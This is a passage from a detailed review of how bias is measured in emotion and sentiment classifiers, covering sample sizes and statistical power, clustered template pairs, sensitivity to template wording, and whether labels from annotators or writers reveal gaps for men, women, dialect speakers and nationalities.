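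Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also object to the practice itself. An average that is correct for a group can still be wrong about a person, and they worry about applications such as mental health, where reading a woman's anger as sadness could affect the help she gets. This argument is strongest when the person's own words are available and gender adds only a few points of accuracy.

To separate inference from stereotype, researchers would need accounts of ordinary events, collected without asking for a particular emotion, along with each writer's gender and the emotion the writer felt. They could then test the model on each account with the true gender, the other gender and no gender. If the model is making a sound inference, it should be most accurate with the true gender and least accurate with the wrong one. If it is relying on a stereotype with no basis in the data, the true gender should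 not help. If the true gender helps a little but the model's gap between men and women is much wider than the real one, the model is exaggerating a real difference. That last comparison should use the model's probabilities, because forcing the model to choose one emotion exaggerates the gap by itself.

The labels would have to come from the writers. In a 1976 experiment that Herbert and colleagues cite, adults watched the same infant's reaction and tended to call it anger if they thought the infant was a boy and fear if they thought it was a girl. A model trained to match labels from observers like these could score well by making the same mistake.

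## How many pairs are enough?

Kadan and colleagues' comparisons of gender and race used between 72 and 2,800 pairs. A test with too few pairs will often miss a real difference between groups, while one with enough pairs will flag a difference too small to matter. The number of pairs can also be misleading, because 1,400 pairs from seven templates hold much less information than 1,400 unrelated pairs.

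### The smallest difference a test can find

Let s be the standard deviation of the score differences, which measures how much they vary from pair to pair. The mean of n independent pairs has a standard error of s / √n, which is roughly how far it typically lands from the true mean. At the 5% level, an observed mean is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true mean were exactly that far out, the observed mean would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true mean has to be another 0.84 standard errors away:

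smallest detectable mean difference ≈ 2.8 × s / √n

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of this formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. It works the same way for comparing two groups in the same sentences. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Number of pairs | Test set of that size | Smallest detectable mean difference |
|---|---|---|
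| 72 | BITS, race | 0.033 |
| 263 | Edited CrowS-Pairs, gender | 0.017 |
| 1,400 | Equity Evaluation Corpus, gender | 0.0075 |

Because of the square root, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many pairs. Detecting a mean difference of 0.01 takes 784 pairs, and detecting one of 0.001 takes 78,400.

Correcting for multiple tests requires more pairs. The strict threshold that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used for their 438 tests raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 4.7, so detecting the same difference takes nearly three times as many pairs.

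The standard deviation of the score differences matters as much as the number of pairs, and it varies a lot. In the 2018 competition, race gaps of about 0.01 were often significant with only 144 comparisons. This would be very unlikely with a standard deviation of 0.10, but averaging over 20 names had removed most of the scatter. On the valence task, Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that the range of a system's score differences was as much as 0.57 for gender but at most 0.15 for race.

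Kadan and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the smallest detectable differences for the other sets. If score differences follow a bell curve centred near zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean absolute difference. That gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 for the template-based gender pairs in the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 0.08 for the crowd-written pairs. The smallest detectable differences would then be about 0.0015 for the template pairs and 0.015 for the crowd-written pairs. The template figure is smaller because there are more template pairs, which accounts for a factor of 2.3, and because their score differences vary less, which accounts for a factor of about 4.

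Whatever reduces the scatter may also reduce the bias. Suppose an explicit emotion word makes every score difference a quarter as large. The mean and the standard deviation both shrink to a quarter, so the t-test gives the same result. Explicit emotion words can therefore make bias harder to detect from the mean absolute difference and counts of class changes, but not from a significance test. This may be why more gender differences were significant in the template set than in the crowd-written pairs, even though the template differences were much smaller.

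### A significant difference can be tiny

Suppose swapping "he" for "she" raises a system's anger score by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Although the bias stays the same, the typical p-value falls from about 0.45 with 1,400 independent pairs to about 0.05 with 10,000 and 0.00006 with 40,000. A tester with seven templates and ten pairs of noun phrases could reach 10,000 pairs just by using 143 emotion words per template instead of 20.

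*Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* found a tiny but highly significant gender difference in GPT-2's sadness scores. Some systems in the 2018 competition had larger gaps that were not significant because they cancelled out.

Whether a difference of 0.01 matters depends on how people use the scores. If a company forwards every message that scores above 0.5 for anger, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.01 changes the decision for one message in a hundred. The shift could be larger in practice because, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out, they changed only one word per sentence, while a longer text may contain several words that indicate gender.

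### Template pairs are not independent

The formula assumes that each pair provides new information, but template pairs don't. In the Equity Evaluation Corpus, each combination of template and emotion word, such as "The conversation with [person] was heartbreaking", appears in 11 gender comparisons. If that wording makes a system score women higher, it will probably affect most of the 11.

Statisticians call such a group a cluster. For clusters of m comparisons whose score differences have a correlation of r, the effective number of comparisons is

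n / (1 + (m - 1) × r)

With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, so 1,584 comparisons carry as much information as 396 independent ones. The next table shows other values, again with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Correlation within a cluster | Effective number of comparisons | Smallest detectable mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,584 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 792 | 0.010 |
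| 0.3 | 396 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 264 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 144 | 0.023 |

A test that ignores the clusters understates the uncertainty in its result. At a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error is twice the reported one, and a system with no average bias would fail a test at the 5% level about 33% of the time. The 2018 gender results mostly still hold because they used a strict threshold. Even if the true standard errors were twice the reported ones, only about 12 of the 219 submissions would be significant by chance, and 167 were.

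Miller measured the effect on real language tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the ordinary one. Sentence pairs may be less affected, since subtracting one score from the other removes anything that raises or lowers both equally. A tester can calculate the correlation from the score differences instead of guessing it.

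### How many sentence shapes?

The figure of 396 applies to conclusions about sentences built from these eleven templates. The figure is closer to 11 for conclusions about sentences with other structures. Even 11 is too high, because the four neutral templates supply only 44 of the 1,584 comparisons, so the overall average depends almost entirely on the other seven.

NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes, for AI tests in general, between a model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate needs a wider interval, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second.

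Psychologists have for decades called this problem the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A researcher who tests people on a few nouns and verbs usually wants to draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, but an ordinary test supports conclusions only about those particular words. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging experiments in which responses varied moderately from one stimulus to the next. Correcting the analysis reduced the standardized effect by an average of 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. In a template test, the templates correspond to the stimuli, and adding names or emotion words is like adding participants, which makes the result look more certain without adding any sentence shapes.

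A calculation shows how quickly extra words stop helping. Suppose the standard deviation is still 0.10, a tenth of the variance comes from differences between templates, and the rest is independent from pair to pair. With T templates, the squared standard error is

0.001 / T + 0.009 / n

For seven templates and 1,540 comparisons, the smallest detectable difference is 0.034, nearly five times what the simple formula gives. Using ten times as many emotion words would barely change it. Doubling the templates to 14 and halving the words in each would lower it to 0.025 with the same number of comparisons. To detect a difference of 0.01, a tester would need about 80 templates, however many words went into each. These figures are slightly too low, because a test with so few templates needs a multiplier above 2.8.

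*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the same thing for tests in which one language model grades another. The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add errors that do not shrink as the number of test items grows. In simulations, ordinary 95% intervals therefore contained the true value less often as the test got larger. In two real applications, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

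However, other choices can affect results more than wording does. In Messing's safety example, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of grader accounted for about 44%. A tester therefore has to measure how much the templates matter.

### Forty rewordings of seven templates

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested whether a template's wording affects the measured bias. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify sentiment using tweets from the 2018 competition, then tested it for gender bias on each of the seven templates with emotion words separately. The model gave significantly more positive scores for men on six templates and showed no significant difference on the seventh.

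The researchers wrote 40 rewordings that kept roughly the same meaning, and a small group of language-processing experts reviewed them. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [word]" became "[Person] is feeling [word] due to the situation". Some rewordings only added an exclamation mark. The verdict changed for 13 of the 40:

- Nine went from a bias towards men to no significant difference.
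- Three went from no significant difference to a bias towards men.
- One went from a bias towards men to a bias towards women.

A single template is therefore a poor basis for a conclusion. But Seshadri and colleagues' title is stronger than these results support. Twelve of the 13 changes were between significant and not significant, and a small change in the scores can be enough to cause that. Even a test with an 80% chance of finding a real difference will miss it in one repeat out of five, on average. Of the 40 rewordings, 28 gave significantly higher scores to men and only one to women. Someone who used all 40 would conclude that this model favours men, as the original templates suggested.

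Some rewordings also changed more than the sentence structure. "[Person] feels [word]" became "[Person] is dealing with a/an [word] situation", which replaces words for feelings with words for events. The experiment used only one trained model. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that measured bias varies between training runs, so another run might have produced different results for some templates.

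Results for other tasks were less stable. One test began with a single template, "[Target] is [attribute]", and measured how often a language model linked positive traits more strongly with men than with women. The share was 22% with the original wording, 67% when "was" replaced "is", and 6% when "can be described as" replaced it.

*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in tests of whether models link occupations with gender. In one test, making the verbs negative ("did not buy" instead of "bought") lowered a model's bias score from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed the ranking of the models. Using random samples of a tenth of the occupations also changed the ranking.

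Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, reworded ordinary test questions and found that the accuracy of small open models changed by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-4.1 mini, the largest change was 8 points. They tested accuracy rather than bias, so these figures don't measure how much rewording would change a difference between groups.

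### Real-world sentences have the opposite problem

Each crowd-written pair usually has its own context, so 263 of them may cover far more sentence shapes than 1,400 template pairs. But they are not fully independent. Pairs that Kadan and colleagues split from the same original share nearly every word, and many pairs probably share a writer, since writers got a bonus for every four pairs. If each contributor wrote four of the 263 pairs, and the score differences for pairs by the same contributor had a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of pairs would be about 202, a much smaller loss than in the template set.

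The bigger problem is that a swap can raise the score in one crowd-written sentence and lower it in the next. Each group also has few examples. The comparisons between religions have 104 sentences per group and a standard deviation roughly estimated at 0.11. The smallest detectable difference is then 0.03, so the test would usually miss average gaps as small as those from the 2018 competition. Splitting the sentences by stereotype would make the results easier to interpret, but cutting a group to a quarter of its size doubles the smallest difference the test can detect.

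A set of real-world sentences can contain far fewer independent examples than its size suggests. Quiroga and colleagues' tweets can provide 23,750 sentences per country, but these come from only 475 original tweets. With a standard deviation of 0.10, treating all the sentences as independent suggests that the test can detect a difference of 0.0018 between two countries. If the system responds in the same way to every version of a tweet, the smallest detectable difference is actually 0.013, because there are only 475 independent observations. Using more names per tweet would give a better estimate of how the system treats names from that country, but would add no information about other tweets.

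### How much labelled data does a claim about errors need?

Testing a claim about error rates requires correct labels, which are expensive. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated how many labelled examples are needed. Suppose a system is 5 percentage points more accurate on one group's examples than on the other's. To be 95% confident that the gap is not zero, a tester would need more than 11,903 examples, divided equally between the groups.

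This is 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, which Ethayarajh describes as the largest set of its kind at the time. WinoBias tests whether systems use gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. With its 3,160 examples, only an observed gap of at least 9.75 points would be enough. Ethayarajh concludes that most such sets are so small that they can identify only the most extreme biases.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for most systems. The calculation uses Bernstein's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors, and assumes the largest possible variance. The variance here is about four times the system's error rate, so only a system that gets nearly everything wrong would reach the maximum. For a system with a 20% error rate, the same formula gives about 2,450 examples, fewer than WinoBias has.

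Unequal group sizes raise the number again. If only a tenth of the examples concern one of the groups, the test needs about 7,000 examples at a 20% error rate. Such imbalance is common in found text.

Sentence pairs need fewer labels than two unrelated sets of sentences because they test both groups with the same sentences. Suppose a system gets only the woman's sentence wrong in 7% of pairs and only the man's in 2%, a gap of 5 percentage points. About 275 labelled pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap. With two unrelated sets and an error rate of around 20%, the same chance would require about 1,000 sentences in each set.

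### How to report the result

A confidence interval gives more information than a p-value. Suppose one system has a mean score difference of 0.004, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.006, and another has a mean of 0.02, with an interval from -0.01 to 0.05. Only the first result is significant, but any bias in that system is very small. The second system could have a gap of 0.05 or none, so calling it unbiased would be a mistake. If a tester decides in advance that differences below, say, 0.01 don't matter, they can call a system acceptable only if the whole interval lies between -0.01 and 0.01.

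The interval has to account for the clusters. Jo and Wilson use a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole questions and keeps all the rewordings of a question together. For template pairs, it works like this:

1. Draw templates at random until there are as many as in the original set, allowing repeats.
2. Average the score differences within each template drawn, then average those results.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
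4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

This procedure gives every template equal weight, so the four neutral templates in the Equity Evaluation Corpus would count for much more than in the usual average. For found sentences, the tester resamples the original tweets, keeping all versions of each tweet together. For crowd-written pairs, versions edited from the same original should also stay together.

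With only seven templates, the bootstrap interval is unreliable and usually too narrow. Seshadri and colleagues' 40 rewordings would reduce the uncertainty about phrasing, but they would still cover only seven kinds of situation.

Alternatively, a mixed-effects model can estimate separately how much the score difference varies between templates, emotion words and identity terms. This suits the Equity Evaluation Corpus, where the same pair of noun phrases appears in every context, so different comparisons can share a noun-phrase pair or a context. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (2025) explains that psychologists use these models when they want conclusions to hold for new participants and new stimuli. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, note that most formulas for planning a study don't cover such designs.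 For reaction-time experiments, they recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example from 40 participants and 40 stimuli. Their advice to plan both quantities also applies to tests of language models, although the specific number does not.

A report should first give effect sizes in the units of the score. The standardized effect size (the mean difference divided by the standard deviation) is useful for comparing systems with different scales, but it can make a tiny bias look substantial. GPT-2's sadness result corresponds to a standardized effect of about 0.3, although the mean difference was at most 0.011. Averaging over names before the calculation inflates the standardized effect further, because it removes variation that a user would encounter. Besides the mean difference and its interval, a report should include the standard deviation, the share of pairs that changed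 class, the number of pairs, and the number of templates or source sentences.

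## When is a correct label needed, and who can supply it?

A tester can compare a system's outputs for a pair of sentences without a correct label, but needs one to show that the system makes more mistakes about one group or on text that one group wrote. The label can come from the emotion word in a template, from outside annotators or from the writer. The tester can also swap the person mentioned in a labeled sentence and keep the existing label. Each of these sources can be wrong in ways that change the measured bias.

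### What agreement within pairs leaves open

A system passes a paired-sentence test if it labels both sentences angry, even if both people are sad, and adding more pairs doesn't reveal an error that depends on the writer. For example, a hypothetical system might predict anger whenever a text contains an anger word, and no emotion otherwise. A tester gives it 200 posts by angry people, each mentioning a relative, then swaps the relative's gender in every post. The swap doesn't change the anger words, so the predictions stay the same and the system passes, even if it misses the anger of writers who don't use those words.

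| Writers | Angry posts | Posts with an anger word | Outputs changed by the swap | Anger recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Men | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% |

The system gives the same result for both sentences in all 200 pairs, because changing "my sister" to "my brother" doesn't add or remove an anger word. Yet it fails to detect anger in twice as many angry men as angry women, an equal-opportunity gap of 0.20. To find this gap, the tester has to know each writer's gender and emotion, which the sentence pairs don't include.

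### The emotion word as a label

Published descriptions of the Equity Evaluation Corpus seem to conflict. Kiritchenko and Mohammad write that it has no gold intensity labels (scores treated as correct). *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* describes the same sentences as having ground-truth emotions.

Both are right, because the emotion word determines a sentence's emotion class but not its intensity. This distinction did not affect the bias results in *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, because all its measures compare outputs with each other rather than with correct labels.

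Some of the emotion classes assigned to words are debatable. The corpus lists "discouraged" under fear and "serious" under sadness, but a discouraged person may well be sad rather than afraid, and a serious conversation need not be sad. These two words appear in 420 of the sentences.

A bigger difficulty is that the emotion word may not describe the person whose emotion is being labelled. In "My sister made me feel angry", the writer is angry, but the sentence doesn't show what the sister feels. She may be sorry, amused or unaware. The task in the 2018 competition was to identify the mental state of the person tweeting, so anger is the correct label for that task. "My sister feels angry", by contrast, gives the sister's emotion but not the writer's.

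In "My sister made me feel angry", the only angry person is the writer, whose gender is unknown. This is acceptable in a pair test, because the version with "my brother" is ambiguous in the same way. But an equal-opportunity test of whether a system recognises women's anger as well as men's should exclude the sentence. Of the seven templates with an emotion word, only three directly state the emotion of the person mentioned: "[person] feels", "The situation makes [person] feel" and "I made [person] feel". They account for 3,600 of the 8,400 sentences.

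### Outside annotators

When a sentence has no emotion word, researchers usually ask people who didn't write it to choose the label. These annotators' judgements can depend on whose emotion they think they are judging.

Some of the clearest evidence of bias in labels comes from photographs of faces. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) compared faces with the same two muscle movements involved in smiling. In all four datasets, the gender of the person pictured still helped predict whether annotators had chosen "happy". Anger labels showed a consistent gender bias in everyday photographs but not in laboratory ones, and race had no systematic effect.

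*Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data* (2019) found that men and women rated emotion in speech differently, but the speaker's gender made no significant difference to the ratings. The study used speech, so it doesn't show how large either effect would be in text.

Dorn and colleagues compared three African American annotators who speak African American Vernacular English with nine annotators who don't. In tweets dense with features of the dialect, the non-speakers saw more disgust, while the speakers saw more of every other emotion. The non-speakers' labels also depended more on swearing and slurs. The average strength of the link between the n-word and an emotion label was 0.29 for non-speakers and 0.17 for speakers. With only three speakers, some of these differences may reflect individual annotators rather than the groups.

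The four best models in that study usually agreed more with the outsiders, including on joy, anger and disgust. The models would therefore probably score higher on this dialect if only outsiders labelled the benchmark than if its speakers did.

### How biased labels distort the equal-opportunity gap

Suppose 100 men and 100 women each write an angry post. Annotators label all the men's posts as angry but only 60 of the women's, and label the other 40 as sad. A system trained on similar labels finds anger in 90 of the men's posts and 54 of the women's, and all 54 are posts the annotators labeled as angry.

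| Correct answer taken from | Men's anger recognised | Women's anger recognised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 90 of 100 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 0 |
| Writers | 90 of 100 (90%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 0.36 |

The annotators' labels hide the gap because the annotators and the system miss the same posts. If the annotators had mislabelled 40 of the women's posts at random, the system would recognise about 54% of the remaining 60, and the measured gap would be about right.

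*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, requiring equal opportunity during training can still produce the best possible classifier when labelling errors have turned some of one group's positive examples into negatives. Requiring equalized odds can't, because that criterion also counts false positives, and a correct prediction on a mislabelled example looks like a false positive.

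Errors in emotion labels are unlikely to be random, though. Systems learn from annotators, and both recognise an emotion more easily when the text names it, so they will probably miss many of the same posts.

Biased labels also do harm during training, before any test. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. In several datasets, the model then recognised a smaller share of that group's positives, while the share for the other group stayed stable. Changing the labels affected fairness considerably more than giving the model fewer examples of the group. The datasets covered subjects such as income and medical images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to emotions.

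### Keeping the label after a swap

A tester can also take a labelled sentence, swap the person mentioned and give the new sentence the same label. This halves the labelling work, and it works well when the original label is right and the emotion doesn't depend on who the person is.

If the original label reflects a stereotype, keeping it after the swap can make a correct answer about the other group count as an error. Suppose annotators label an angry woman's outburst "sadness", and the tester changes "she" to "he" but keeps the label. A system that calls the woman sad and the man angry is biased, but it would be marked wrong only for the man, even though anger is the right answer for both.

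The obvious remedy is to hide the person's identity from the annotators. They could label a version with "[person]" in place of the name or pronoun, and the tester could then add the identity terms.

### Asking the writer

The writer of a text knows things about its emotion that readers cannot see. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people in the United States shared a total of 729 of their own social media posts and chose every emotion they had expressed in each from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six other people labelled each post: three who matched the writer in age group, gender and race, and three who differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

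With the writers' labels as the correct answers, the average F1 score was 0.32 for annotators who resembled the writers, 0.28 for the other annotators and 0.40 for the language models. Choosing similar annotators therefore helps only a little. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race barely changed their scores.

The scores are low partly because the list is fine-grained. An annotator who chooses joy when the writer chose excitement gets no credit, even though both emotions are positive. Agreement was close to perfect on posts that named the emotion or used phrases like "thank you". It was poor on posts such as one introducing a pet dove, which the writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. This is a problem for testers, because outsiders are worst at labelling the sentences that most need an outside label.

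Writers' labels can also be unreliable. Some writers chose "neutral" for posts with clear emotional language, and Li and colleagues suspected that other labels were careless but had no way to check. The posts were also up to a year old when the writers labelled them.

Writers may also remember how strongly they felt rather than judge what they put into words. Braun, Goudbeek and Krahmer (2020), in *Emotional Words*, asked 30 students in the Netherlands to describe four experiences each and had 60 other students read the descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 9, the writers rated pleasant events outside their control at 7.90 on average, and the readers rated them at 7.05. For unpleasant events outside the writers' control, the averages were 1.73 and 2.43. The differences were smaller and not significant for events the writers had controlled.

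However, agreement about the emotions of individual words was almost as low among the readers alone (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement) as it was with the writer included (0.30). Much of the disagreement between writers and readers may therefore just reflect how hard the task is.

The correct label depends on the use. A mental health service needs to know what the writer feels, while a company testing an announcement needs to know what emotion readers see in it. A system that is fair by one of these standards can be unfair by the other.

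### 1.7 million posts by men and women

Writers' own labels make it possible to test on a large scale whether a system is biased against some groups of writers. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) uses posts from TalkLife, a social network for sharing emotional experiences. Users tag each post with their mood and can give their gender. The researchers kept 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 men and women, written between 2011 and 2019 and tagged with one of 16 moods, such as "Lonely", "Furious" or "Excited".

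The researchers tested 18 models, including dictionary-based tools such as VADER, trained sentiment and emotion classifiers, and nine open language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Because the models use different categories, they converted every output to positive, negative or neutral. A post tagged "Angry" therefore counts as correct if a model labels it sad, and as an error only if the converted label is positive or neutral.

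The preregistered main analysis covered the nine models that are not large language models. It measured how often a model reversed the sentiment, calling a negative post positive or a positive post negative. These errors were significantly more common for men's posts in all 18 combinations of model and sentiment, in 43 of 45 combinations of model and emotion, and in 115 of 144 combinations of model and mood tag. No combination showed significantly more errors for women's posts. The large language models, which the researchers added later, also made more errors on men's posts.

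To express the size of the gap, Smirnov and colleagues compare the shares of posts that a model classifies correctly:

relative gap = (1 - error rate for women) / (1 - error rate for men) - 1

With error rates of 20% for women and 28% for men, the gap is 0.80 / 0.72 - 1, or about 11%. If equal shares of men and women felt lonely, this model would detect loneliness at a rate about 11% higher among women. The actual gap was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, and as high as 50%. Averaged over the models, it was 24% for "Excited" and 17% for "Furious", but 5% for "Angry" and 4% for "Annoyed".

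Smirnov and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake such a gap for a real change in mood. For comparison, they cite a 40% rise in sadness on US social media after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died. But their formula is for the extreme case of comparing an all-female sample with an all-male one. In the example above, if the share of women in a sample fell from 60% to 40%, detected emotion would fall by only about 2%.

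The overall finding is probably sound. The significance tests treat every post as independent, although the average user wrote about 12 posts. Even if correlation between posts by the same user cut the effective number of posts to a quarter, more than 400,000 would remain. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all classified the same posts.

The cause is less clear. Men may put less of what they feel into words, or the models may have learned from labels by annotators who misread men. Men may also use the mood tags differently, for example by adding "Excited" to a flat, factual post. No classifier could detect the emotion from the text of such a post.

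Human readers show a similar gap. Smirnov and colleagues also analysed 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events from another dataset. The emotion word had been removed from each description, and five annotators had guessed the emotion. The annotators were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. The majority answer was wrong for 23.4% of men's descriptions and 18.2% of women's (p = 0.047). Comparing majority answers is the fairer test because five guesses about one description are not independent, but the result is borderline.

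Nobody told the annotators the writers' gender, so a stereotype about men or women is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The men's descriptions may have been harder to read. If so, better training labels might reduce the gap in the models but wouldn't remove it.

Zhou and Srivastava (2024) reached a milder conclusion in *Investigating gender and racial-ethnic biases in sentiment analysis of language*. They found some measurement bias by gender but none by race or ethnicity. Women expressed more emotion on average and varied more. They found no evidence of predictive bias, which in psychological testing means that the same score predicts an outcome differently for different groups. The higher average for women is not necessarily an error, since women may really express more emotion. Only labels from the people who wrote the texts can show whether they do or whether the system overlooks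 men's emotions.

Swapping the person mentioned could not have revealed the TalkLife gap. In a post about the writer's own feelings, the person who matters is "I", which has no gender to swap. Changing "my girlfriend" to "my boyfriend" may affect what a model infers about the writer, but it doesn't change the writer's phrasing. In the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the same two researchers wrote every template, so a system could give both sentences in each pair the same score and still miss more of men's emotions than women's.

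### Swapping the wording

A pair test can check for bias related to who wrote a text by keeping the meaning and changing the phrasing to something that another group is more likely to use. *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis* (Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa, 2019) did this for non-native English speakers, who tend to prefer words that resemble words in their own language. A French speaker, for example, is more likely than a German speaker to write "fatigue" instead of "weariness".

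They used one template, "Talking about [object] made me feel [emotion word]", and filled the first blank with either such a word or its synonym, as in "deficit" and "shortage". They had 292 word pairs for French, 32 for Spanish and 45 for Italian. Combining each word with the 40 emotion words from the Equity Evaluation Corpus produced 29,520 sentences, which they ran through four tools that score text with sentiment dictionaries.

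The French-derived words changed the scores significantly in all four tools. SentimentR gave different scores for 133 of the 292 pairs, while TextBlob's sentiment score differed for only 19. Two tools showed significant differences for Spanish. None did for Italian, because none of the Italian word pairs were in the dictionaries.

The 40 emotion words added little information. For the tool Afinn, the p-value for French was the same for all four emotions (0.01114), as one would expect from a tool that only adds up the scores of individual words.

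The two words in a pair also probably don't always deserve the same score. "Boutique" and "dress shop" differ slightly in meaning, and nobody labelled the sentences. Zhiltsova and colleagues removed most of the differences in scores by giving each word its synonym's score, which makes the tools consistent but doesn't show that they became more accurate. Native speakers write "deficit" and "fatigue" too, so the test measures sensitivity to certain words. Testing whether the tools make more errors on text by French speakers would require labelled text by French speakers.

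### Real tweets in another dialect

Dorn and colleagues used labeled real tweets, so they could measure errors directly. The models found too much anger in African American Vernacular English and also missed joy. GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in tweets dense with the dialect as in other tweets, and SpanEmo 1.8 times as often. GPT-4o-mini's average miss rate for joy was only 9%, so the fourfold ratio means roughly 14% in the dialect-dense tweets and 4% in the others.

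In these comparisons, only the three annotators who speak the dialect decided the labels for tweets dense with it, while all 12 contributed labels for the other tweets. A quarter of the dialect tweets had a single annotator. The three speakers tended to see more joy than the other nine did, so a model has more joy to miss in the dialect tweets, which may account for part of the gap in missed joy. They also tended to see more anger, which should reduce false alarms for anger in those tweets, so the difference in annotators is unlikely to explain the excess anger.

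Members of the community labeled the tweets, but the people who wrote them did not. Dorn and colleagues also didn't know the writers' race. They sorted the tweets by features of the dialect, which not all African Americans use and some people who aren't African American do.

They then ran several models on 2.7 million unlabelled tweets from Los Angeles. The models predicted anger more often in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27) and less often in those with a larger share of white residents (-0.51). These correlations alone can't show whether the models were wrong or people in some neighbourhoods posted angrier tweets. Model error probably explains part of the pattern, given the high rate of false alarms in the labelled sample, but measuring how much would require labelled tweets from those neighbourhoods.

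## Do template results predict results on real text?

Developers test a system with templates to find out how it will treat the messages it receives in use. Template results may rank groups correctly by how favourably the system scores them, but make the gaps between groups look much smaller or larger than they are in real text. The evidence on whether templates predict the ranking is mixed, though they sometimes do it well, and most of the evidence suggests that they predict the size of the gaps poorly.

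### Names from 38 countries

Quiroga and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They measured bias in the same models with original templates, versions that a language model had rewritten to look like tweets or Wikipedia discussion comments, and real sentences from those two sources. They inserted 50 popular names from each of 38 countries into all of these. Five sentiment models scored the sentences from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, and five toxicity models scored those from the Identity Phrase Templates Test Set, a template set for classifiers that detect abusive comments.

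For each country, the researchers calculated how far the scores for its names were from the average for all countries. This gave 38 numbers per model for each test set. They then correlated the numbers from the templates with those from the found sentences. A correlation of 1 means the two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The lowest correlations were 0.49 for the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 0.24 for the toxicity templates. In those cases, the templates account for about 24% and 6% of the variation between countries in results on the found sentences. A developer who used the templates to find the nationalities that a system treats unusually would often pick the wrong ones.

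The article gives only these two correlations as numbers and shows the rest in bar charts. The charts' scales suggest that both worst cases came from the Wikipedia comments. For tweets, the scales start above 0.5, and the one for the Equity Evaluation Corpus extends to 1.0, so the best correlations there were probably above 0.9. Results on the same templates can apparently predict results on real text well for one model and source, and poorly for another.

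The rewritten versions of the Equity Evaluation Corpus consistently matched the found sentences better than the original did, especially for tweets. Rewriting also improved the toxicity templates. The charts don't give exact values for the improvement. The Equity Evaluation Corpus had little room to improve, since its average error seems to have been below 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 before rewriting.

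It isn't clear that the more realistic style caused the improvement. The smallest of the three rewriting models used far too many emojis for its sentences to pass as real tweets, but its versions also beat the original. Greater variety could also explain the improvement, because the language models rewrote each of the corpus's 144 contexts separately. If the tweet-style sentences matched the Wikipedia comments as well as they matched the tweets, variety would be the more likely cause.

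The measure also counts only how far each country's score is from the average, not whether it is above or below. In the article's worked example, made-up scores average 0.207 for Spanish names, 0.193 for American names and 0.199 overall, so Spain is 0.008 above the average and the United States is 0.006 below it. If real tweets put Spain 0.008 below the average and the United States 0.006 above it, the distances would be the same and the templates would look like perfect predictors.

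This matters even more for gender, where Quiroga and colleagues also found smaller errors after rewriting. Two groups are always equally far from their average, so distances alone can't show whether the templates and the real sentences favour the same group.

### Varied templates and four real datasets

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, report much higher correlations. They tested how language models judge politicians, countries and companies when only the name in a sentence changes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 templates for each task, each based on a few random keywords and a label that the sentence had to convey without stating it. In one template, a country announces an ambitious plan but cannot support its funding claims when its partners ask for proof. The right label is "not credible", whether the country is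 Sweden or Algeria.

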